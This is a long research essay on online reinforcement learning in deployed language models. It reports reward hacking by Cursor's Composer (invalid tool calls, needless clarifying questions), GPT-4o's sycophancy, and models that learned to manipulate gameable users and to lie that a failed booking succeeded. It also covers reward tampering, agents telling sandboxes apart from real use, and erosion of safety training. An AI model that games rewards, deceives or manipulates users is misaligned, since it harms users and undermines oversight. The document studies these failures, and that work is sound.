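Byrnes thinks post-training mostly makes some of a pretrained model's habits more common and seldom creates new ones. Preference training uses far less computation than pretraining, and a KL penalty often keeps the model close to its starting point. Training on checkable tasks uses more, but as he understands it, most of that computation goes to generating attempts, with relatively few updates to the weights. He adds that this may change if developers expand such training enough, and that people should then worry more about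 deception.

One way to test his view is to give a model many attempts at the same problem before and after reinforcement. On his figures, the pretrained model would have a 63% chance of finding the proof at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance in 5,000. The fully trained model, which succeeds in 30% of attempts, would need only 13 to reach 99%. The pretrained model should catch up with enough attempts if reinforcement only selects from what the model can already do, but should keep failing if reinforcement creates a new ability.

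Byrnes cites a 2025 paper that ran this kind of test, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Its main result favours selection, because the models trained by reinforcement did better with a few attempts but the original models did better with many. Byrnes is unsure how far to trust the numbers. A commenter on his post replied that researchers at the large laboratories reject the general conclusion and are investing heavily in more varied reinforcement. The commenter thought that selection might describe models trained on the scale of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, but probably not its successors. This opinion was second-hand and came without measurements.

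Reinforcement can create new behaviour in some settings. AlphaZero learned its games without imitating human play. AlphaProof, a later Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs, is closer than AlphaZero to a language model that keeps learning. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Both systems could make many attempts and get an exact verdict on each one, from the rules of a game or from a proof checker. A model that learns from customers has fewer chances to experiment, and customers' verdicts are less reliable. Reinforcement is therefore more likely to select among existing behaviours than to create new ones in a product such as Cursor Tab, where the model must already produce a suggestion before anyone can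 accept it.

Selection alone can transform a model's behaviour if it continues for long enough. In the earlier illustration, sincere kindness outweighed conditional kindness by 12 to 1. Suppose each update increases conditional kindness by 1% relative to sincere kindness. After 360 updates, about a month at Tab's pace, conditional kindness is three times as common as sincere kindness. If each update instead reduces it by 1%, sincere kindness outweighs it by more than 400 to 1. Since the model creates nothing new in either case, a safety argument that calls reinforcement mere selection also needs to establish which behaviour the reward favours and how long training will last.

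### Success by any means

Byrnes gives two kinds of evidence that training on success favours deception. Experienced users reported in 2025 that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than their predecessors. Anthropic and OpenAI also acknowledged that some of their training environments had faults that let a model succeed by cheating. He describes the effect as an exchange rate, at which developers trade some of a model's sincerity for competence. Better environments improve the rate, but he does not know whether developers can avoid the loss of sincerity entirely.

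One reply to *Foom & Doom 2* pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet visibly cheated on programming tasks, and that Claude 4 cheated much less after Anthropic worked on the problem. Byrnes agreed that developers can correct cheating they can see. He is more concerned about a system that waits to deceive until correction is impossible. A penalty for observed deception can teach a model either to be honest or to avoid getting caught, and the reward alone does not distinguish between the two. Anthropic's success is therefore good evidence that developers can reduce visible cheating, but much weaker evidence that they can reduce hidden cheating. The users' reports are limited in a similar way because they also cover only cheating that people noticed.

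*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, an essay by a researcher who used to prove theorems about power-seeking, argues against a stronger version of Byrnes's third premise. It says that thousands of hours of work were misdirected because of a confused belief that reinforcement learning produces systems that maximise reward. The policy gradient formula supports part of this criticism. In the formula, the reward multiplies changes to the weights, and a model can learn from it without representing or wanting the reward. A modest form of Byrnes's premise still holds, because the same formula strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, honest or not, but this is not enough to support his prediction of an AI that ruthlessly pursues its goals.

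*Foom & Doom 2* imagines the objection that too much reinforcement would make a language model useless before it became dangerous. A model trained too hard on the scores of another model that predicts human preferences may print "bean bean bean" because the scoring model mistakenly rates that text highly. Byrnes answers that this reflects the weakness of present algorithms, and that a brain's reward learning produces capable planners. His answer depends on an algorithm that nobody has invented yet. A simpler reply for models that learn from live use is that users would reject such output, so their feedback would correct this failure, but it would not correct harmful answers that pleased them.

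### Learning that accumulates

The fourth premise comes from a comparison with evolution and science. Both generate variations, select those that work, and build new variations on them. Byrnes argues that an AI with all three abilities could go arbitrarily far beyond existing human knowledge, as modern science has gone beyond the science of ancient Egypt. In 2025 he thought public models lacked at least one of the three. A person who discovers a mistake can make a lasting correction to their beliefs, and scientists can correct the next edition of a textbook, but a language model could accumulate discoveries only within one context window or when its developer trained it again.

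Online reinforcement in deployment partly supplies what was missing, because it selects behaviour and stores the result in the weights. Whether it leads to open-ended learning depends on how much variation the model generates. Tab only predicts edits, so it has little room to try anything new. An agent that ran a business for months could try new strategies and build on those that worked. Byrnes's concern applies much more strongly to the agent, even if both systems use the same algorithm and update equally often.

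Present online reinforcement also differs from human learning in its timing. Byrnes describes a scientist who stares into space for ten minutes and then answers a hard question. What she learns in the first five minutes changes her brain and makes the thinking of the next five possible. Present online reinforcement changes a model's weights between batches of requests, so they stay fixed while the model works out an answer. Developers can at least save and examine the version that produced a given answer.

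Byrnes concludes that an AI with good intentions at one moment becomes a different AI as it runs. New knowledge may reveal options that never arose when its developers judged those intentions. This does not show that the intentions will get worse, since people also gain new options throughout their lives and many remain decent. Byrnes would attribute this to innate social drives that keep rewarding decency, so the comparison would reassure him only about systems with similar drives. A language model has habits learned from text, and the fourth premise concerns whether those habits would last without such drives.

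### The case for learning mainly from experience

Some leading researchers want AI to develop in the direction that worries Byrnes. David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the field, argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but cannot take AI far beyond them. They predict agents that become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. Such an agent would learn from a continuous stream of experience instead of having short, separate conversations as a chatbot does. It would act in the world as well as through text, receive rewards based on measurable results, and reason in ways that need not copy human thought.

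Both men like to show audiences a film of an infant exploring its toys, as NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) and Physics World report. Infants learn a great deal that nobody has written down for them. This and the AlphaProof example support the claim about ability, but neither shows that a system will treat people well.

Silver and Sutton propose a way to keep their agents under control. If a user asked an agent to improve her fitness, a neural network would combine her heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward. She would also say how satisfied she was, and this feedback would adjust the network. The agent would optimise measurements of the world, and a smaller amount of human feedback would correct which measurements it optimised. An agent that learned this way while serving her would be doing online reinforcement learning in deployment.

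In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes accepts the earlier paper's prediction about how powerful AI will learn but rejects its plan for controlling that AI. An agent rewarded for the steps a user's tracker records could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. A more powerful agent could force the user to exercise and stop her from switching the agent off. Feedback corrects such faults if people notice them in time, but Byrnes argues that an agent good enough at planning would anticipate the correction, treat it as an obstacle, and hide the fault.

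Cheating a step counter takes little planning, while coercion takes far more power than a fitness assistant has. The user would probably notice the cheating and complain, and Silver and Sutton's feedback is meant to handle that case. Byrnes's objection is strongest against relying on the plan for the superhuman agents that Silver and Sutton predict. The infant in their film also supports his argument, because it explores with a reward system that will later make friendship and approval feel good, and nobody knows how to write that part of the system for a machine.

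### Whether today's models are evidence about later ones

Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, went further than Byrnes. Ruthenis held that the old arguments for catastrophe concern systems that can plot privately towards long-term goals, as humans can. Optimists had argued that language models do not work like this and that their training could not produce it. Ruthenis agreed, but argued that the inability to plan as people do, which makes language models safe, also prevents them from becoming general intelligences. On this account, researchers who remove the limit to gain ability will remove the safety as well.

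Ruthenis worried that a researcher might correctly conclude that current models are safe, but remember the conclusion without its premises. If she later found a small change in architecture that overcame some limitation, she might still think of the system as a language model with a minor improvement, even though the change had made one of the premises false.

Critics replied that the title was overstated. One thought that researchers could learn a lot that matters for general AI from careful experiments on current models, even if the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is weak evidence. The same critic doubted that great ability requires hidden planning. A system might do complex planning only in written steps that people can read, and the critic put the chance of automating research with such a system at about 15%. Others considered this more likely, though one supporter of the idea warned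 that rewarding the written steps in training would encourage models to conceal their reasoning.

Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been accurate, and accepted that current training shows something about how reinforcement and optimisation affect a system. Ruthenis's main claim was still that the limits of current models may not apply to a general intelligence. For a language model that keeps learning, the point about training matters more than the main claim, because experiments on how rewards change today's models are direct evidence about the process that would change such a model, at least while its abilities stay similar. A record of good behaviour from a chatbot with frozen weights is much less informative, because it was produced before that process began.

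The strict division between safe and dangerous systems also fits the later history poorly. Language models gained new abilities from training on checkable tasks, and according to the reports that Byrnes cites, they also lied and cheated more. Both changes were gradual, which is consistent with the warning that models may become less safe as they become more capable, but gradual change gives developers more opportunity to notice the problem than Ruthenis's scenario allows.

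### How far the argument reaches a model that starts from text

Byrnes's strongest conclusion is about an AI that never imitates people. Such a system would have learned no kindness from people, so he expects it to be ruthless unless someone designs a reward that makes it value kindness for its own sake. This conclusion does not apply to a chatbot that keeps learning by reinforcement, because the chatbot starts with habits learned from human text.

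In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects that if these hybrid language models ever become general intelligences, reward will determine much more of their behaviour and pretraining much less, and they will learn continuously. The reasons for trusting today's models would then weaken together. He doesn't say how much reinforcement this would take, so his argument gives no grounds for calling Tab dangerous and doesn't predict when a more general agent would become dangerous.

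Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, replied to Byrnes that a developer could move gradually from one kind of system to the other, for instance by making a language model one component of a reward-driven planner. He expects many safety techniques to carry over, including preference training and methods for studying a network's internal workings. Another commenter also hoped to develop such techniques on intermediate systems, but feared that the techniques might fail when developers added the last missing ability. Gradual change makes it easier to check each premise, but the premises may still be false at the end.

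If a model learns first by imitating people and then from reward in deployment, imitation is a reason to expect good behaviour at the start, but a weaker one as reward changes the behaviours that matter. Developers can measure part of this change by keeping the checkpoint from before deployment and comparing how often it and the current model deceive, refuse or break a rule on the same prompts. They cannot use the imitation argument to predict whether behaviour will improve or worsen. In Fallah and colleagues' experiment, the reward measured obedience to rules, and the model became more obedient. In most products, the reward depends on satisfying users or finishing tasks, which can favour honesty in one case and flattery in another.

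## What rewards from live use teach a model

In live training, developers share control of the tasks and rewards with users, and a sandbox no longer contains the model's mistakes. Both changes matter for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor has published an account of what live training achieved and what went wrong.

### Cursor Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer edits files, searches a programmer's code and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Its ordinary reinforcement learning takes place in sandboxes, and Cursor has said it needs hundreds of thousands of them at once, according to the software developer Simon Willison. A sandbox can imitate a computer closely, but the person who gives the instructions and judges the result is much harder to imitate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) gives this difficulty as the reason for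 also training on live use.

At the start of each cycle, software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, turns them into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then runs its test suites, including CursorBench, on the new checkpoint to look for significant regressions, and deploys the checkpoint if the results are good. Each cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release four or five checkpoints a day.

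As with Tab, frequent releases keep the training data close to what the current model would produce. With older data, training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Jackson and colleagues say that the reward is noisy even with fresh data and that progress requires large batches.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often after live training. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. How often edits stay is a better measure than how often users press a key to accept them, because the programmer has had time to read and run the code, but insecure code can stay too. Jackson and colleagues give no base rates or sample sizes, so it is hard to say how much the improvements matter.

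### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Live training also produced two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

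Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose a task has a 20% chance of success, and Cursor gives +1 for success and −1 for failure. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

A broken call receives no penalty, because Cursor throws the example away. Let q be the probability that Composer makes an honest attempt rather than a broken call, and let a single weight control q, as in the earlier example of Tab. Only the honest attempts reach the trainer, so the policy gradient for that weight is q(1 − q) × (−0.6). When q is 0.9, the gradient is −0.054, so training makes honest attempts less likely. Since the two probabilities add up to one, broken calls become more common, even though they never earn a reward.

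Cursor corrected this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also scores −1, the gradient becomes q(1 − q) × (−0.6 + 1), or +0.036, and training favours the honest attempt. The correction works at any level of difficulty, because an honest attempt with a chance of success p has an expected reward of 2p − 1, which is higher than −1 whenever p is above zero. Under the old rule, an honest attempt was better than a discarded call only when p was above 50%.

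Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but the calculation does not depend on any intention to cheat. It also shows why choosing the reward function isn't enough. Even if Cursor's rewards for success and failure were sensible, discarding some examples would still have changed what the model learned. Time limits or errors in logging could have the same effect.

In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, so it receives no penalty for code it doesn't write. The same incentive led Tab to stay silent when a suggestion would probably fail. Cursor wanted that from Tab, but a programmer who has given an agent a job usually wants the job done.

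Cursor could not count every question as a failure, because a question is the right response to an ambiguous request. According to Jackson and colleagues, the incentive to ask questions never reversed because of a quirk in the reward, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function.

### When users expose a hack

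Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but argue that it is less likely to succeed. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users want their work done and complain when it isn't, so Cursor sees each attempted hack as a bug report.

This is plausible for hacks that annoy the user immediately. Anyone who asks for a change to a program and gets an unnecessary question will notice. But users' dissatisfaction did not automatically correct Composer, because the training system discarded the relevant behaviour or failed to penalise it. Cursor's staff had to find and fix the fault. Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, but the two hacks arose because the reward did not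 capture what users wanted.

The argument is weaker when harm takes time to appear. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a security flaw may go unnoticed for months. If it takes 30 days to find a flaw, Cursor could update Composer 144 times before then, and any of those updates might reward more code with similar problems.

Some failures go unnoticed because they look like success. An agent that can't make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests, and a busy programmer might accept the result. Other failures harm people who give no feedback. If the finished program leaks its customers' data, those customers can't rate the agent's work in Cursor. The programmer could even know about the risk and approve the code because the leak would harm someone else.

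Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before they return to the user, who will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. This feedback should be clearer and may reveal some failures that earlier feedback would miss. But it will arrive after the agent has done more work, and it still won't represent people outside the conversation.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Users' ratings can mislead a developer, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had trained the new version before release, partly on feedback it had already collected, so the update did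 not involve online learning.

The new training added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. For illustration, suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than an honest one, while users' ratings score it 0.6 higher. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, training favours flattery when

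0.6w − 0.2(1 − w) > 0

This is true whenever w is above 0.25. A developer who raised w from 0.2 to 0.3 would reverse what the model learns without changing either signal.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, and it trusted the positive results over the testers' doubts. By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the sycophancy clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

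Live use revealed the fault within days, as Cursor's argument would predict. But live users' ratings had also helped cause the fault and helped the update pass its A/B test. In the three days before OpenAI first intervened, a system on Composer's schedule could have made about 14 updates. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results were good.

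Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that such training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers. For example, flattery will become more common if 30% of all the model's answers flatter the user but 50% of its high-reward answers do. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy through every checkpoint of fully open training pipelines and concludes that it arises mainly in pretraining and in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers.

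The two papers can both be right, because later rewards can amplify a habit that began in pretraining. For a model that learns in deployment, whether users reward the habit matters more than where it began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises discouraging evidence from ELEPHANT, a benchmark for social sycophancy. On average, the 11 models tested protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more than people did. In 48% of cases, they supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. The datasets used for preference training rewarded such behaviour.

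Even a reward for pleasantness alone could make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown that ratings could teach worse behaviour than flattery. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained for safety. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models, and their approval or disapproval provided the data for an update. The updated model then talked to users in the next round. Apart from the simulated users, this is close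 to learning in deployment.

The researchers chose situations where they expected feedback to reward harm. One model acted as a therapist for users who wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or commit violence, and it learned to give it. Another tried to book travel with a tool that failed. Users could not see the failure, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to raise doubts about the trip. In other tests, models left out the risks of a harmful action or agreed with extreme political opinions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and often carried over from one kind of task to another.

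Most real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that harmful advice could win their approval. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and treated the rest appropriately.

The average reward explains why a small minority is enough. Suppose ordinary users rate honest advice 0.5 and harmful advice −1, while gameable users rate honest advice −0.5 and harmful advice +1. These scores are invented, but the 2% share of gameable users comes from the experiment.

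| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 0.48 |
| Gives everyone harmful advice | −0.96 |
| Gives harmful advice only to gameable users | 0.51 |

In conversations with gameable users, harmful advice scores 1.5 more than honest advice, so training strongly rewards the model for telling these users apart from others. A developer who looked only at the average would see a gain of 0.03, which looks harmless.

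Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, which did little to reduce the harm but made the model look better on safety benchmarks. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which was harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change from the original model, and they showed none when only 2% of users were gameable.

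The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though they had not trained the model on written reasoning. A reader might conclude that the model meant well, but Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

These results show that ratings can teach a model targeted manipulation. They don't show how often this would happen with real people, because the study didn't include any. The researchers acknowledge that the feedback in their test about harmful actions was unrealistic. They found similar results in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

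Feedback from users can teach a model to target people who seem lonely or gullible, because a user may reveal these traits in the same conversation that produces the reward. Feedback from paid raters mostly avoids this danger. The model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

Rewards from other sources can expose some hidden failures. The judge in Wang and colleagues' OpenClaw-RL would see the error message from a failed booking command and mark the command as a failure. But if the model then told the user that the booking had succeeded and the user thanked it, the judge might still reward the lie.

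### Changing the users

A model can also earn more reward because its users change. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. Their main example is a news service that tries to predict what its readers will click. It can become more accurate by improving its predictions or by making its readers more predictable, either by driving some of them away or by changing the interests of those who stay. Such changes can also be good, as when an effective collision alarm reduces the number of near-collisions it encounters.

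Suppose a chatbot that flatters people begins with 500 users who like flattery and 500 who don't. Each month, 5% of the first group and 20% of the second leave. After six months, about 368 and 131 remain. If the first group approves of 90% of answers and the second approves of 50%, the average approval rate rises from 70% to almost 80%, although the model has not improved. Further training would then use feedback mainly from people who like flattery.

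*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users who noticed sycophancy stopped conversing with the system and used it only for practical tasks. One user described coming to accept the sycophancy out of loneliness.

Whether training encourages a model to change its users depends on the algorithm. The policy gradient formula for Tab treats the states as fixed, so it gives a suggestion no credit for its effect on who uses the editor next month. Krueger and colleagues would say that the incentive exists but is hidden from the learner. They showed that changing the training method can reveal the incentive even if the reward stays the same.

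Krueger and colleagues used a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperation therefore represents giving up reward now to create a more favourable environment later. They wanted an agent that considered only the current reward. An ordinary policy gradient method produced one, and it defected.

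They then trained many such agents in parallel, periodically replacing the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Agents that happened to cooperate scored higher and were more likely to survive, so cooperation often spread in large populations, even though the learning rule inside each agent was as short-sighted as before.

Companies make a similar selection when they run A/B tests. If each version of a chatbot serves its own group of users for several weeks, the version with the most satisfied group may have changed its users or driven the critics away. The effect is probably weaker than in the game, because companies compare only a few versions. To prevent this effect, Krueger and colleagues rotated the agents between environments so an agent could not benefit from changes it had caused. Rotation largely worked in the game but failed in their simulation of a news service. That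 simulation assumed that showing people an article would increase their interest in the subject, so it is not evidence of how easily real people change.

### Influencing the source of the reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable agent would try to control its reward signal. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* (Hear This Idea), Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is, from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. Given everything the agent has seen, its reward could depend on either the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera.

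The agent can test these explanations by holding paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which rules out the first explanation. No experiment can rule out the second, because every reward arrives through the camera. An agent that maximizes its long-term reward would then protect its control of the camera, including from people trying to remove the paper.

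The conclusion requires several assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at working out where its reward comes from, and it must plan rationally under uncertainty. It must also take the second explanation seriously from the start, have an easy way to test it, and be powerful enough to secure the camera. Cohen says that a chess program would fail the third requirement, because winning at chess is a far simpler explanation of its rewards than a theory about people and computers on Earth. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he nevertheless used a six-assumption version of the argument to put the probability of human extinction above 35%.

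The earlier objection that a model can learn from reward without wanting it applies even to an agent that understands where its reward comes from. A person may know that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it. The argument would apply to an agent that pursued reward, whatever its reason, but nobody has established that reinforcement learning would produce such an agent.

Present systems that learn from live use can affect the process that calculates their reward without planning to. Composer's broken calls kept its failures out of the training data, and the booking model earned approval by changing what users believed. Both behaviours could arise from trial and error alone, so they aren't evidence that either model had a goal of controlling the reward system. A frozen model receives no reward while people use it, so nothing it does to the reward process can reinforce its behaviour.

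One remedy Cohen suggests is an agent that considers only its next reward. Judging by Krueger and colleagues' game, a company could undo this precaution by the way it chooses between versions of the agent.

### Mistakes that a later update cannot undo

Reinforcement learning corrects a mistake only after the model has made it and someone has scored it. The update changes what the model is likely to do next, but it can't restore a deleted file that had no backup, recall a payment or make a published password secret again.

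Frequent updates do little to prevent rare, irreversible mistakes. Suppose an agent handles a million tasks a day and deletes something irreplaceable once in every 100,000. In a five-hour cycle it handles about 208,000 tasks, so about two irreversible deletions occur before the first update. Those two examples then have little influence on the update because the batch is so large. As the mistake becomes rarer, the trainer receives fewer examples of it, and the model must keep deleting things for training to reduce the rate further. A larger penalty makes each example count for more, but it applies only after someone has lost something.

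A programmer who keeps earlier versions of the code can reverse most of Composer's edits, but the commands Composer runs may affect things outside the code, where no earlier version exists. Developers therefore need safeguards that act before a mistake takes effect, such as backups, delayed payments or a person's approval for deletions.

Training an agent in a sandbox before release can make harmful actions rarer if the agent behaves the same way outside. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently. A sandbox may also fail to contain the agent. In 2026, OpenAI's agents reached outside systems during training.

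If a safeguard blocks a harmful action, the developer also has to decide how to score the attempt. Discarding the attempt would recreate the fault in Composer's training, because on difficult tasks a forbidden action would score better than an honest failure. Penalising it avoids that problem but could teach the agent to choose harmful actions that the safeguard doesn't recognise, much as the booking model replaced its lies with subtler persuasion.

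## Whether safety training survives further learning

Rewards from live use can favour harmful behaviour, but developers train models extensively against such behaviour before deployment. Further learning may preserve or erode the effects of that training. Drift is the accumulated change in behaviour between the checkpoint that testers examined and the one now in use. Developers want most drift, such as when a coding assistant learns a new programming library. Drift becomes a safety problem when the model loses a safe habit, such as refusing to help with a poisoning, or acquires a harmful one.

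A model's refusals depend on the same weights as its other skills, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nothing keeps the two separate. An update that makes the model better at writing code can therefore also change which requests it refuses.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues define goal drift as an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time. It can affect even a model whose weights are fixed, as text builds up in its context during a long task. Unlike drift in the weights, it ends with the session.

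### How harmless training weakens refusals

Some companies let customers upload data to customise a model. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) imitated such a service in *Unforgotten Safety*. They taught LLaMA2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-weight model, to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 school mathematics problems with worked answers. The problems were harmless, but the model then complied with 66.0% of the harmful requests in three test sets. The rate was 46.4% when the model was trained on Python programming instead, and 6.2% when it was trained on classifying film reviews by sentiment.

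Alssum and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which seems to damage safety more than reinforcement does. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement on mathematics and programming tasks that a program could check, and tested them on about 1,400 unsafe prompts. The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement. It rose by 24.8 points in models that had learned mathematics from example answers.

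This average makes reinforcement look slightly safer than it is, because three of the six reinforced models started from versions without instruction training, which already refused few unsafe requests. One of these versions gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the prompts in the largest test set before Cho's training began. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, is a better guide because it refused most unsafe requests before reinforcement. Its rate of harmful answers to the same prompts rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after reinforcement, more than sampling error would explain. Two models that other teams had made from it by supervised fine-tuning reached 27.5% and 50.3%. On the four smaller test sets, reinforcement changed Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's rate by no more than about two percentage points.

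*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation. Reinforcement mostly selects among answers that a model already gives, so it tends to change the model less than training on example answers can. The paper demonstrates this with a small network that had to label handwritten digits as odd or even, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. The network forgot more of an earlier task under supervised fine-tuning, which imposed arbitrary correct labels, than under reinforcement, which let it keep the correct labels it already tended to give.

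The KL divergence from the original network accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in that experiment, and 71% in language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the example labels that kept the network closest to the original, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. How far training moved the network therefore mattered more than the training method. This is less reassuring for a deployed model, because thousands of reinforcement updates can together move it far from where it started.

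Other evidence for the link between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between the two, so KL divergence accounts for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. Both papers measure forgetting of general skills, such as answering exam questions, and a model might lose its refusals at a different rate.

### When reinforcement leaves safety alone

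Cho and colleagues also worked out when reinforcement would have no effect on safety. Write p₀(r) for the starting model's probability of taking a certain route r to an answer, and g(r) for the chance that this route earns the reward. If training with a KL penalty reaches its optimum, the new probability is proportional to

p₀(r) · e^(g(r)/β)

where β is again the price of moving away from the starting model. Routes that succeed more often become more common. If safe and unsafe routes succeed equally often, both grow by the same factor and the share of safe answers stays where it was.

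Checkable mathematics comes close to meeting this condition, because a model's ability to solve an equation has little to do with its willingness to explain how to commit a crime. Users' approval may not meet it at all. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers to a type of question are unsafe, and that users approve of 80% of the unsafe answers and 50% of the safe ones. With β at 0.1, training on approval multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by e³, or about 20, and the share of unsafe answers rises to 17%. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.001 or less in their training, so the penalty gave very little protection. Their models stayed fairly safe mainly because the reward had almost no connection with safety.

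### Safety gains that lasted

An agent can do harm while carrying out a harmless request, for example by deleting family photographs when asked to free disk space. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied such mistakes with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. Other language models scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

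Plaut expected to find safe agents and to watch helpfulness training spoil them. But the four open models in the study, which had 7 to 14 billion weights, were unsafe from the start. They usually acted at the first opportunity without checking what the user meant. One guessed a patient's new dose of a diabetes drug and entered it in her record. Plaut therefore trained the models for safety first and for helpfulness second, and measured how much of the safety gain remained:

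(S₁₂ − S₂) / (S₁ − S₂)

Here S₁ is the safety score after safety training alone, S₂ the score after helpfulness training alone, and S₁₂ the score after both in that order. A value of 1 means helpfulness training did no damage to safety, and 0 means it erased the gain from safety training. The average was 0.84, with individual models between 0.64 and 1.05.

This is the best evidence that safety training can last, but it is a less severe test than learning in deployment. Plaut used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on a fixed collection of better and worse attempts. The model never tried new behaviour to see what would earn approval, so it could not discover the sort of manipulation that Williams and colleagues found. Plaut also could not rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much.

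The models went through only one round of helpfulness training, so the experiment cannot show whether later rounds would keep eroding the gain at the same rate or whether the losses would level off. If every later round kept 84% of the remaining gain, 17% would be left after ten rounds. The experiment does suggest that rewarding helpfulness makes models less safe. Across all the training runs, models that became more helpful became less safe, and a straight-line fit accounted for 77% of the variation. This happened even though the training data included attempts that were both safe and helpful, such as looking up the missing information before acting.

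### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. For example, a model that learns to cheat on programming exercises might then become deceptive in unrelated conversations. This differs from forgetting because the model acquires a harmful tendency that the training examples did not directly teach.

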